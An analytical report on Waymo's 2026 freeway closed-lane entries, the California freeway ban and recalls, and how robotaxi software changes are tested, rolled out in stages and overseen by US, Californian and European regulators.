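### California's ban and the second recall

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, one day short of a year after public freeway rides began. It called the company's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment. The DMV can impose such a restriction because Waymo needs state permits to operate. The ban covers testing as well as passenger service, though Kelety reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

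Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets on the same day. The DMV had no authority over Phoenix, Miami or Austin, but a shared fault would also affect cars in those cities. The order and the national pause became public only on 17 November.

Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) counts this as Waymo's second freeway pause of the year. Including the April restrictions and the narrower limits of 6 November, it was the fourth round of freeway limits in seven months. Each round after the first followed entries that the earlier measures hadn't prevented. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) relays comments from Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who described the ban as "more of a firm hand than we've seen before". He expected it to hurt Waymo's airport business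 most, since many airports are slow to reach by surface streets.

To have the ban lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. This requires more than preventing more entries like those in Burlingame, because a car that stayed behind cones but still drove around patrol cars would not meet the requirement.

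Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, 617 more than the June recall. According to The Straits Times, Waymo said that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo had not finished a remedy when it filed. Its driverless cars are staying off freeways until it has one, and Engadget's report on the two recalls said the pause was still in force.

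According to Potter, Waymo called the autumn episodes "largely isolated incidents", but the dates make that hard to accept. Five entries occurred on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. This pattern looks more like several cars repeating one error, as one would expect when they share software. The 24 entries may therefore represent far fewer separate closures, so the number of cars alone is a poor measure of how many different situations the software mishandled.

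### Possible reasons for the recurrence

The June change may have failed from the start. The recall record lists no entries from 25 June to 30 September, but this 98-day gap does not show that the new software worked, even for a while. The old software went 150 days without a listed entry, from the start of public freeway rides in November 2025 to the first Phoenix entry. The autumn count may also begin on 1 October only because Waymo reviewed events from that date onwards.

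The change may also have worked for closures like those of April and May but not for others. The two recalls offer some support for this. The June defect concerned "freeway construction zones", while the November one concerns closed freeway lanes, which could include lanes closed for a crash or by the police. But the Burlingame entries were in an active construction closure, which the June update was meant to keep cars out of, so if the update was too narrow, it missed some construction zones too.

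A later release could have undone a change that had worked, as happened when Waymo's new prediction method altered the effect of its old rule near school buses. One candidate is the update on officers' hand signals, which AutoSpies reports Waymo began installing in mid-September and finished installing in early November. At least eight of the closed-lane entries happened in that period, but no source connects them with the update, and the overlap alone is weak evidence. Waymo had also expanded its service area in the Bay Area, Sacramento and San Diego in August, so its cars may have met more closures or different ones.

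More driving could even hide an improvement. If the June update had cut the share of closures the cars entered from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000, but the cars then met four times as many closures, the number of entries would have stayed the same. Waymo's June filing gives the number of entries but not the number of closures the cars handled correctly.

It is also unclear how many of the 11 entries involved sixth-generation cars, because the public accounts don't break them down by generation. The June recall excluded every vehicle that couldn't drive on freeways without a driver, while the November recall includes both generations. If some of the autumn entries involved sixth-generation cars, those entries would be weaker evidence of how well the June software worked in the older cars.

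Waymo could test these explanations by replaying the closures in closed-loop simulation with its June and October releases. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | June release at the spring closures | June release at the autumn closures | October release at the autumn closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The June change never worked | Enters | Enters | Enters |
| It covered too few cases | Stays out | Enters | Enters |
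| A later release undid it | Stays out | Stays out | Enters |

The 11 autumn entries may not all follow the same pattern. If the June release stays out of the Burlingame closure but enters one from early October, Waymo has both a regression to reverse and a gap that its June update never covered. Restoring the June behaviour would then prevent only some of the entries.

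## How a changed rule is tested and released in stages

Suppose engineers at a robotaxi company want their cars to stop waiting at stray cones. They propose a rule, "discount a lone cone", that would let a car pass a single cone in its lane at walking pace, without asking a remote assistant, if nothing else suggests a closure. The company, the proposal and its figures are invented.

The engineers need a limit they can test, so they allow one wrongly passed cone in 10,000. This is stricter than the earlier comparison, in which ignoring a cone was better than asking an assistant only if fewer than about 3 such cones in 10,000 were meaningful. To meet the limit, starting from the earlier 5% chance of a closure, the other evidence (a clear view, no signs, no workers, no published roadworks) would have to be about 500 times as likely at a stray cone as at a real closure, which is a demanding requirement.

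### The test matrix

The engineers sort scenes by the factors that should affect the car's response: the number of cones (one, two, or at least five), their position (in the lane, at its edge, on the pavement, or on the bonnet), whether there are signs, whether there are workers, the speed limit (three bands), visibility (three levels), and whether the map lists roadworks. That makes 864 combinations, a few of them unrealistic, such as five cones on a bonnet. The new rule applies to exactly one combination. In the rest, the car must respond as it did before, unless the old response was wrong.

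A badly written rule is most likely to apply by mistake to the twelve combinations that differ from the target scene in only one respect. The table shows eight of them, along with the target scene and a full taper.

| Cones | Position | Signs | Workers | Speed limit | Visibility | Map | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In lane | None | None | 25 mph | Clear | No work | Pass at walking pace (new) |
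| 2 | In lane | None | None | 25 mph | Clear | No work | Stop and ask |
| 1 | Lane edge | None | None | 25 mph | Clear | No work | Stop and ask |
| 1 | Pavement | None | None | 25 mph | Clear | No work | Keep to lane centre |
| 1 | In lane | Roadworks | None | 25 mph | Clear | No work | Stop and ask |
| 1 | In lane | None | One at kerb | 25 mph | Clear | No work | Stop and ask |
| 1 | In lane | None | None | 65 mph | Clear | No work | Slow early, change lanes |
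| 1 | In lane | None | None | 25 mph | Lorry hides road ahead | No work | Stop and ask |
| 1 | In lane | None | None | 25 mph | Clear | Work listed | Stop and ask |
| 13 | Taper | Roadworks | Several | 65 mph | Clear | Work listed | Merge before the taper |

Changing one thing at a time, as in the edited cone scenes described earlier, also works for whole routes. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for driving models in simulation, pairs each altered route with an ordinary one at the same location and with the same traffic. The engineers could likewise pair a route that has one cone with an otherwise identical route that has two.

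They also have to run the matrix on sensor data, because a test that gives the planner the correct number of cones can't reveal errors in counting them. If a parked van hides the second cone, the software will count one and apply the new rule where it shouldn't.

### Replay, simulation, track and silent running

The cheapest test is replay, in which engineers run the old and new releases on recordings of past drives and list every scene where their decisions differ. If the releases differ in 400 of 100,000 scenes, and 390 of those involve a lone cone in clear view, the engineers should look closely at the other ten.

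Replay can't show what would happen once the new release acts differently from the recorded car. If the recorded car waited two minutes at a cone, the recording contains only the view from that spot, not what the new release would encounter a car's length further on. Waymo (2026) compares replay to stepping into a video where the traffic doesn't react to the car, and calls it insufficient.

Results from such open-loop tests can also be a poor guide to closed-loop results. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a public driving dataset. Open-loop and closed-loop measures of how often the car came within one second of a collision at intersections had a correlation of only about 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

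In closed-loop simulation, the car can carry out its decision, and a simulated worker can step out from behind a van as the car moves slowly past the cone. Each run should start well before the cone comes into view. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a simulator that generates camera views and starts from a stretch of recording before the event, so that the driving model has time to perceive it and respond. Engineers can rerun a scene in which an old release failed and check whether the new one still fails.

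Generative simulators can add scenes that no car has recorded. Waymo (2026) introduced one in February for rare and complex situations. But engineers still have to think of the scene or have a method that finds it. If no simulation includes wet concrete with a single cone beside it, the new rule could pass every simulated test and a real car following it could still drive into the concrete.

On a closed track, engineers can use a real car, real cones and a dummy worker. They test the brakes and sensors in real rain or low sun, which simulators only approximate. But a team that resets each scene by hand might manage 40 runs a day, and it will probably place the cones according to the manual rather than where the wind or a tired crew would leave them.

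The last method is silent running, often called shadow mode. The new software runs on cars in service and receives live sensor data, but the old release still drives. If 4,000 cars each meet a lone cone every other day, the engineers get 2,000 decisions a day from real streets. As with replay, the car never carries out the new decision, so its consequences remain unknown. Someone also has to check whether each cone marked a real hazard or closure, because otherwise the engineers can't tell a correct decision to pass from a dangerous one.

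### How well simulation predicts the road

A simulator can miss a real fault or report one that doesn't occur in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm. It reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, of which only 61 reported more than one kind of measure among sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. It warns that a simulator with realistic content may still give pass and fail results that differ from those on the road.

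Both errors appeared in a small experiment. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car round indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the drives in simulation. They also tried two mixtures, one in which the real car received simulated sensor data and one in which it used its own sensors while software drew virtual objects into the data. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a crash or off the track.

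| System and course | Real car | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Separate stages, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |

The middle row is the worrying one for anyone approving a release, because the system had no failures in the simulator but failed half the time in the real car. When the team gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs, so perception had caused the failures. They did not appear in the simulator because it used ideal sensor data.

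There were few runs, and a model car in a laboratory is very different from a robotaxi in traffic. Still, the last column suggests a good way to test the lone-cone rule. Engineers could drive a real car on an empty track and add virtual workers to its sensor data without putting anyone at risk.

Companies report much closer agreement for ordinary driving. Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, compared real drives with reconstructions of the same scenes. The correlation was above 0.9 for two measures, the distance to the nearest vehicle and the distance from the lane centre. They use simulated results to sharpen an average from real drives. With *n* real drives that each have a simulated twin, *k* further simulated drives and a correlation *ρ*, the variance of the estimated average is

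(1/*n*) × (1 − *ρ*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)) × Var(*F*)

Here *F* is the real-world measure. At intersections, 138 real drives and 781 extra simulated ones gave as precise an estimate of the distance to the nearest vehicle as 807 real drives would have. When Luo and colleagues tried the method on a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and simulation saved almost no real-world testing.

The method estimates averages, and Luo and colleagues leave rare failures to future work. It could help little in testing the lone-cone rule. If no real drive includes a wrongly passed cone, *F* is zero every time and the simulated results have nothing to correlate with.

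Waabi, a self-driving company, reports a "realism score" of 99.7% for its simulator. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, defines it as

score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

The score is based on the distance between the paths that the same software drives in a real scene and in its simulated copy. Pairing the scenes is sound, since two sets of drives can have the same amount of hard braking for completely different reasons. But the score is an average, so it can be high even if the simulation handles closures badly. If 997 of 1,000 pairs matched perfectly and the other three had a relative distance of 1, the score would be 99.7%, and all three could be closures. Urtasun's five examples, with scores from 99.0% to 99.8%, show lane changes, merges and an exit ramp.

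Wayve, another developer, makes a similar claim with less detail. It says early studies of its GAIA-3 model found that simulated tests closely mirrored real driving, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

In a survey of people who test self-driving cars, reported in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about half of the follow-up responses mentioned that simulation may fail to capture real conditions such as lighting and sensor noise.

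In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, objects to companies using simulated data both to build their simulators and to validate them, a practice she expects to cause deaths. Philip Koopman asks in the same article, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" His question applies to Waymo in particular because, according to its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), one foundation model underlies the driver, the simulator and the "critic" that evaluates the driving. If that model misrepresents how crews use single cones, the driver could make a mistake, the simulator could leave out the scene that would expose it, and the critic could approve the result.

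Waymo replied to Axios with its crash record, which is evidence about its driving overall but not about its simulator. It also said internal benchmarks show that its simulator is the most realistic to date, but gave no figures. Waabi's answer was more relevant because it at least compared simulated and real driving. Urtasun wants companies to prove their simulators are realistic before regulators rely on simulated tests.

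Simulation is still useful for checking the 863 combinations that must not change. Urtasun notes that even a standard simulator can catch regressions. If the old release merges at a simulated taper and the new one doesn't, engineers have something to investigate even if the simulated cones look crude, but they can rely on a pass only if the simulator is realistic.

### How many clean encounters are enough

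Suppose the new release passes *n* lone cones and never passes a meaningful one. If each encounter independently has a chance *p* of going wrong, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, engineers can rule out any *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest remaining value satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

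*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters go wrong, the engineers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If there is one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of encounters, so they need about 47,000 in total.

With silent running on 4,000 cars, the fleet meets 30,000 lone cones in 15 days. The engineers also want to show that the new release enters fewer than 1 in 10,000 closed lanes, which again takes 30,000 encounters without an error. If each car meets a closure in its own lane once every 20 days, the fleet meets 200 a day and the test takes 150 days. By then, a company that sends out 25 releases a year will have sent out about ten newer ones.

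One solution is to count evidence from earlier releases. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains that Waymo uses data from previously approved versions that "remain behaviorally relevant". This is reasonable if the engineers know what a change affects. Waymo's cars went wrong near school buses after a change to prediction, not to the rule itself, so an unchanged rule would have been a poor reason to keep using the old evidence.

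Simulation seems to offer another way out, since a data centre could run 30,000 closures overnight. But where would the scenes come from? Suppose engineers take 100 recorded closures and make 300 versions of each, with the cones moved a few inches or the sky a little darker. If the software misreads the layout of one closure, it will probably fail most of the 300 versions, and if it reads the layout correctly, it will pass most of them. The versions are like 300 cars with the same release. A rough formula for the number of independent scenes is

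*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of versions of each closure and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 1, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to only 100 independent runs, and if the car passes them all, the engineers can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3%. With a correlation of 0.1, the runs are equivalent to about 970 independent runs, which lowers the bound to 0.3%. To bring the bound closer to 1 in 10,000, the engineers need to test more closures rather than more versions of the same ones.

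The bound also applies only to the kind of encounter in the sample. If the software handles 30,000 simulated closures without a failure, that bounds its failure rate only in the simulator. The same result on roads in Phoenix would bound the rate only in Phoenix.

### The first 200 cars

After the tests, the engineers install the release on 200 of the 4,000 cars. Suppose the rule is worse than they think, and one encounter in 1,000 ends with a car passing a cone that meant something. With half an encounter per car per day, the expected number of such events in 14 days is

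200 × 0.5 × 0.001 × 14 = 1.4

A release that fails at ten times the limit has about a 75% chance (1 − e^(−1.4)) of causing at least one incident in two weeks, and so a one-in-four chance of causing none. Two weeks without an incident would cover 1,400 encounters and put an upper bound of about 0.2% on the failure rate, which is 21 times the limit.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, the engineers need a test large enough that they expect three. They could run the 200 cars for 30 days or use about 430 cars for 14 days. They could also keep the original two-week stage and add a second, with 1,000 cars for a week. They would expect another 3.5 events in that week, and the chance of seeing at least one across both stages would rise to 99%. A faulty rule would cause about five wrong passes over the three weeks, compared with 42 if every car had received the release on the first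 day.

In the pilot, the rule's benefit will appear long before its harm. The 200 cars meet 100 lone cones a day. If each cone used to cause a two-minute wait for remote assistance, managers will see the waits disappear on the first day, but the first wrong pass is not expected until about the tenth. A company that judges the pilot by its results so far will tend to widen it too early.

The engineers should spread the 200 test cars over different cities and times of day, because cars in one dry city will meet few cones in heavy rain. The other 3,800 cars serve as a comparison. If needless stops fall in both groups, the cause may be something other than the new rule, such as the end of a large building project.

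When a new release corrects a dangerous fault, releasing it in stages leaves some cars with the fault for longer. If the old release makes the same mistake once in 1,000 encounters, the 3,800 cars still waiting for the correction will make it about 27 times in those 14 days. The company can keep the waiting cars away from the hazard, speed up the stages, or accept the mistakes.

### When to stop and how to go back

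The arithmetic holds only if somebody notices each event, which is doubtful for this rule because a car that passes a meaningful cone keeps driving, whereas one that stops for no reason holds up traffic and calls for help. The engineers should therefore record and review every pass. At five minutes each, reviewing 100 passes a day would take one person about eight hours. Reviewing every pass for the full fleet would take about 20 people, so most companies would presumably check a sample and miss some events. If reviewers catch only half the events, the chance of noticing at least one in the 14-day pilot falls from 75% to 50%.

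The engineers should decide before the pilot what would end it. Suppose they stop it after one wrong pass, or after two:

| Pilot ends after | If 1 encounter in 1,000 goes wrong | If 1 in 10,000 goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong pass | 75% chance of stopping | 13% chance of stopping |
| Two wrong passes | 41% chance of stopping | 1% chance of stopping |

Waiting for a second event nearly halves the chance of catching the bad release. Stopping after the first will sometimes delay a good release by a few weeks, but that seems minor compared with 4,000 cars passing cones they shouldn't. Writing the criterion down early also makes it harder to dismiss the first event as a fluke.

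To stop the pilot, the company must be able to undo the change. It can reinstall the previous release or, if engineers built the rule with a switch, turn the rule off remotely. The switch is faster because the car keeps the rest of its software. But switching off the rule doesn't restore the old release, because the new one usually contains other changes. For instance, the remedy for the school bus fault came with other enhancements, according to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA. Engineers should therefore run the test matrix twice, with the rule on and with it off. They also need to check that the old release still works with the current map, because otherwise reinstalling it may introduce a new fault.

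As a stopgap, the company could turn the rule off at night or on any street with a work permit, or keep cars off those streets altogether. These limits on operating scope leave the fault in place and keep the company from gathering evidence about it. If no car meets a lone cone at night, a month without a wrong pass at night doesn't show that the rule works.

People disagree about how much has to go wrong before a company should restrict its cars. In his comments on the school bus cases, Koopman points out that Waymo could have used the online apps that track school buses to keep its cars away from them. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he says Waymo's engineers failed three times to achieve reasonable behaviour around stopped buses, and he calls on the company to stop driving near them. He argues that the safety benefits Waymo hopes to bring later don't excuse what its cars do now. But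 Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Koopman has the stronger argument. A period of restricted driving and monitoring should test the belief that a fix is sufficient, and the incidents in Austin continued after the rollout. One of them, which the NTSB is investigating, involved a bus on a special-needs route on 14 January 2026.

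### What Waymo publishes about its release decisions

Waymo has published more about how it approves releases than most companies have. In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo promises to do the same analysis before a safety-relevant software update as before the first driverless service. It testified to the US Senate that it judges readiness for a particular system configuration, operating scope and scale of mileage.

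Favarò and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, list twelve criteria for that judgement. Several would apply to the lone-cone rule:

- **Impeded progress** covers improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve, measured against target rates. This is where the rule would look good.
- **Rules of the road compliance** includes success rates per encounter for selected behaviours. A wrongly passed cone would count here.
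- **Vulnerable road users** covers driving close to pedestrians and cyclists, so it would include a worker behind the cone.
- **Predicted collision risk** includes a comparison with earlier releases to find regressions.
- **Field safety** covers monitoring after release, with partial or complete suspension of the service as a possible response.

Each criterion has an owner, who reports on the release to a steering committee of senior leaders. The committee recommends a decision and the Safety Board makes it. Besides approving or rejecting the release, the board can exclude conditions such as dense fog from the operating scope, cap the fleet's mileage, divide the mileage among cities, and set a plan for a phased rollout with extra monitoring. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to change them after seeing the results.

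The paper gives no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. They think the risks can't yet all be combined into one figure, so the board weighs the criteria by judgement, and none formally outranks the others. For the lone-cone rule, the board would have to decide how many fewer needless stops justify one more wrong pass, and the paper doesn't show what it would decide.

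The criteria also don't include the public threshold for standing down that Koopman asks for. Favarò and colleagues write that a single event can block a release or restrict one already in use, and that both have happened. This shows that the company is willing to stop, but doesn't show what leads it to do so.

The paper appeared in May 2025, three months before Waymo released the software that made its cars drive past school buses. The approval process appears careful, but even a careful process can miss a regression that engineers didn't think to test for.

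### Standards and the safety case

Two standards describe what engineers should do after a change. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. With the lone-cone rule, for example, the car could run its code exactly as written and still drive into a closure. Under this standard, developers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, set criteria for acceptable risk and targets for testing, and keep looking for unknown hazards once the cars are in use. After adding the rule, they would have to repeat the analysis for everything it affects. A hidden second cone and a crew that marks a hole with one cone would both be triggering conditions.

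UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, centres on the safety case. This is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use, with evidence for each claim. The standard sets no maximum failure rate and leaves the choice of tests to the developer, who must justify it. When the software or its surroundings change, the developer has to work out which claims still hold and renew the evidence for the others. Part of the case for the lone-cone rule might look like this:

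| Claim | Evidence | Changes that reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| When the software counts one cone, there is only one | Labelled recordings, silent running | New perception software, new sensors |
| The car can stop for a worker who steps out as it passes | Track tests with a dummy | New brakes, a higher passing speed |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the cones it passes are meaningful | Reviewed passes from the fleet | A new city, new habits among road crews |

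The third claim can become false even if the car doesn't change. If a city's crews start marking small holes with one cone instead of three, the evidence is immediately out of date, and only continued review of real passes would reveal this.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's own approach. According to the 2025 paper, Waymo uses its safety case to record how the approval process works and then to challenge whether it works as claimed. Certified safety experts who did not develop the process write the case, and another reviewer checks it for bias. That separation should help, since engineers who have spent months on a rule for cones are less likely to notice its flaws. But the paper describes that reviewer as internal too, so everyone who checks the argument works for the company that wants to send out the release.

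## Who checks a rule change: recalls, permits and prior approval

In the United States, a company that changes how its driverless cars respond to cones can usually install the change across its fleet without showing it to anyone outside the company. Federal law deals with defects after they appear. California requires permits, but they mostly cover where, when and how fast the cars drive. Regulators in Europe and China see more before an update goes out, though European rules leave many decisions to the manufacturer.

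### Federal law: the report comes afterwards

US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale, and it doesn't approve driving software either. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and none specifies how an automated driving system should treat a cone.

NHTSA's main power over driving software comes from the law on defects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, a manufacturer must report a defect within five working days of determining that it is safety-related. Time spent investigating before that decision doesn't count toward the five days. In the first freeway recall, Waymo reported on 12 June 2026, according to NHTSA. The report met the deadline because Waymo's Safety Board had decided on the recall four days earlier, although 25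 days had passed since the Bay Area entries.

According to *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*, the public recall report must include the defect, the vehicles affected, the main events behind the decision, the remedy and a schedule. The first version only has to name the manufacturer, identify the vehicles and describe the defect. The manufacturer can add the rest as it becomes available.

The duty to report depends on knowing about the defect, so a company can file before or after it has a fix. Waymo filed its school bus recall three weeks after it finished installing the hotfix. It filed the flood recall before it had a final remedy, and NHTSA marked that recall "Remedy Not Supplied" in its reply.

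A manufacturer must also submit its programme for remedying the defect, as the federal notice *Motor vehicle safety standards* explains, but it doesn't have to wait for NHTSA to approve it. Waymo sent NHTSA the list of changes in its June freeway update three days after it finished installing them.

After a recall, the manufacturer must send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, over about five years. The quarterly reports give the number of vehicles that have received the remedy. This number is useful when owners have to take their cars to a garage, because many never do. Waymo owns its cars and can update all of them in two weeks, so the number soon reaches 100% and does not show whether the cars now stay out of closed lanes.

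### Investigations and recall queries

NHTSA can also open an investigation itself. The agency says its Office of Defects Investigation has more than 90 staff to cover vehicles and equipment nationwide. *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, a guide from the law firm Honigman, explains that the agency looks for trends in complaints, warranty claims, injury claims and media reports, then scores a possible defect by its frequency, severity and detectability.

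Some of those sources are less useful for robotaxis. The company owns the cars, so no private owners file warranty claims, and an empty car that drives through a taper has no passenger to complain. The first outside evidence may be a video from a passer-by or a school bus camera. With only a few such videos, investigators would also score the problem low for frequency unless they took into account that every car in the fleet runs the same software.

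NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* lists four types of defect investigation: defect petitions, preliminary evaluations, engineering analyses and recall queries. The consultancy Stout explains in *Q & A about Q's* that the agency opens a recall query when a remedy appears inadequate or a recall appears to cover too few vehicles. A low completion rate leads to an audit query instead. The recall query into Waymo's school bus fix, RQ26006, is about whether the remedy worked, since every affected car already had it.

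If a query confirms the problem, the manufacturer may file a new recall or widen the old one, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. An investigation can also end because the company has updated its software. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that this happened with a Waymo investigation that NHTSA opened in May 2024 after 22 reports of collisions and possible traffic violations.

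The recall query is the closest thing in federal law to an outside check on a changed driving rule, but it comes late. NHTSA opened RQ26006 almost a year after Waymo had finished installing the hotfix.

### What California approves in advance

California requires a company to get its permits in stages. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the rules that the state's DMV adopted in April. For ordinary cars, the company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer the cars to the public.

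Once a company has a deployment permit, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that need approval first. They are a different level of automation, a new type of road, a new area, a maximum speed more than 15 mph higher, a new vehicle model, different days or hours, and the removal of a restricted condition named in the permit. A changed driving rule is not on the list, as these examples show:

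| Change | DMV approval first? |
|---|---|
| Pass a lone cone at walking pace | No |
| Rank closed lanes below other freeway hazards | No |
| Enter work zones that the permit lists as a restricted condition | Yes |
| Drive on freeways for the first time | Yes |

The first and third changes could involve almost the same code, but the third needs approval because it widens the operating scope. The first changes how the car behaves within its existing scope. The prediction method Waymo introduced in August 2025, which made its cars drive past school buses, would not have needed approval under this list.

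The company may still have to tell the DMV after it changes a rule. If the information in its permit application changes and the company doesn't report this within ten business days, the DMV can suspend the permit with 30 days' notice. If the application described how the cars respond to construction zones, a new cone rule might make that description out of date. The text doesn't specify how detailed a description must be for this duty to apply.

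For any of the seven listed changes, the company must submit an updated description of its safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles. That mileage is too low to show that a change is safe at closures. Even if a car met a closed lane every mile, it would have only 25,000 encounters, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 encounters without a failure.

The safety case could make up for this, but the California DMV doesn't require companies to submit the full evidence behind it. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says companies must describe how their evidence supports the case, because the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV also doesn't prescribe a standard, since no single one covers automated driving systems. It can consult outside experts and ask for more information.

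San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, objected to this approach while the rules were still in draft. It complained in *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (2025) of "over-reliance on general descriptions rather than documented performance". The agency expected every applicant to claim that its cars interact safely with emergency crews, but police and traffic officers kept reporting that driverless cars drove around them when they tried to close a lane or road. Motorcycle officers escorting dignitaries had to stop directly in front of the cars, one officer per car, to keep them still.

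SFMTA sent that letter in December 2025, eleven months before a Waymo car tried to get past the highway patrol's traffic break on Interstate 280. A stricter application might not have caught the fault, but public officials had already seen similar behaviour and had asked the DMV to require evidence about it.

A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, regulates passenger service. In August 2026 it ruled on Waymo's request to update its passenger safety plan to cover new areas and a new vehicle (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026). The commission's review can delay an expansion. The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations* reports that in 2024 the commission put Waymo's expansion in Los Angeles and the Bay Area on hold after city agencies protested, then approved it the following month, allowing highway driving at up to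 65 mph.

The commission based that approval partly on Waymo's "attention to continuous evaluation and improvement" of its technology and safety practices. It refused Los Angeles an evidentiary hearing because it found no material facts in dispute. Waymo's cars later drove into closed freeway lanes, which shows the limits of approving a company's general approach. However, the software was also very different by 2026, and a one-off approval in 2024 can't cover two years of later releases.

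### What California can do afterwards

The April rules give the DMV more ways to act against a company that already has a permit. Its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes "targeted operational restrictions", and the adopted text includes them. The DMV can reduce the company's fleet, exclude a road type, area or kind of weather, shorten operating hours, or require a test driver in the car. If it finds an imminent hazard, the restriction takes effect at once. The company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

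The DMV used this approach in its freeway ban of 11 November, which it will lift only when Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. When a ban like this prompts a software change, the DMV can therefore require evidence before driverless cars use the new software on freeways. It can't routinely do this for an ordinary release.

A federal recall can also lead to state action. The company must send the DMV a copy of its recall report on the day it files with NHTSA, and the DMV may immediately suspend the permit for vehicles with an open recall of their driving system. The state can therefore stop cars whose fault has no remedy yet. The possibility of suspension could also make a company slower to declare a defect it can't yet fix, though the DMV doesn't have to use this power, and the five-day deadline still applies once the company determines that the defect exists.

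Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. The DMV's announcement says officers can "cite" companies, but the adopted text sets no fine. The Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025) reports that the underlying law allowed tickets before legislators weakened it, and that Arizona and Texas let officers cite the car's registered owner. A Teamsters union official compared the California notice to a "courtesy note".

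When a fleet shares a fault, the information in these notices probably matters more than a fine would, since a few hundred dollars would hardly affect a company of Waymo's size. After a notice, the DMV can ask the company to identify all similar incidents and give the software version in each car. If ten notices about closed lanes all involved cars with the same release, and none involved cars with the previous one, the DMV would have good reason to suspect that the new release introduced the fault.

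That depends on officers issuing the notices. SFMTA warned that the draft form relied too much on a written narrative, which officers might have to complete at the station, and asked for tick boxes like those on an ordinary ticket. It also wanted companies to report citations from speed cameras and other automatic systems, which don't depend on an officer having time to stop a car. The adopted article doesn't require this.

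The rules also let emergency officials close an area to driverless cars by sending the company an electronic message. The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving it. If police close a street this way after a crash, the cars don't have to work out the closure from a few cones. A road crew that puts one cone beside an open manhole can't send such a message, so the cars still have to interpret that cone.

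### Europe, Britain and China

UN Regulation 156, which the European Union, Britain, Japan and others apply, focuses on how a manufacturer manages updates. To get a vehicle type approved, a manufacturer must first show an authority that it can identify which cars an update affects, test the update, install it safely and keep records. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then assesses whether each update affects anything the vehicle's approval covers. If so, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which may extend the approval or require new tests. If not, it can release the update without asking the authority.

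The regulation therefore requires an outsider to check the process, but the manufacturer is the first to judge whether each change affects the approval. This is a weak point for faults like the one near school buses, because a team that considers a new prediction method a routine improvement may also conclude that it doesn't affect the approval.

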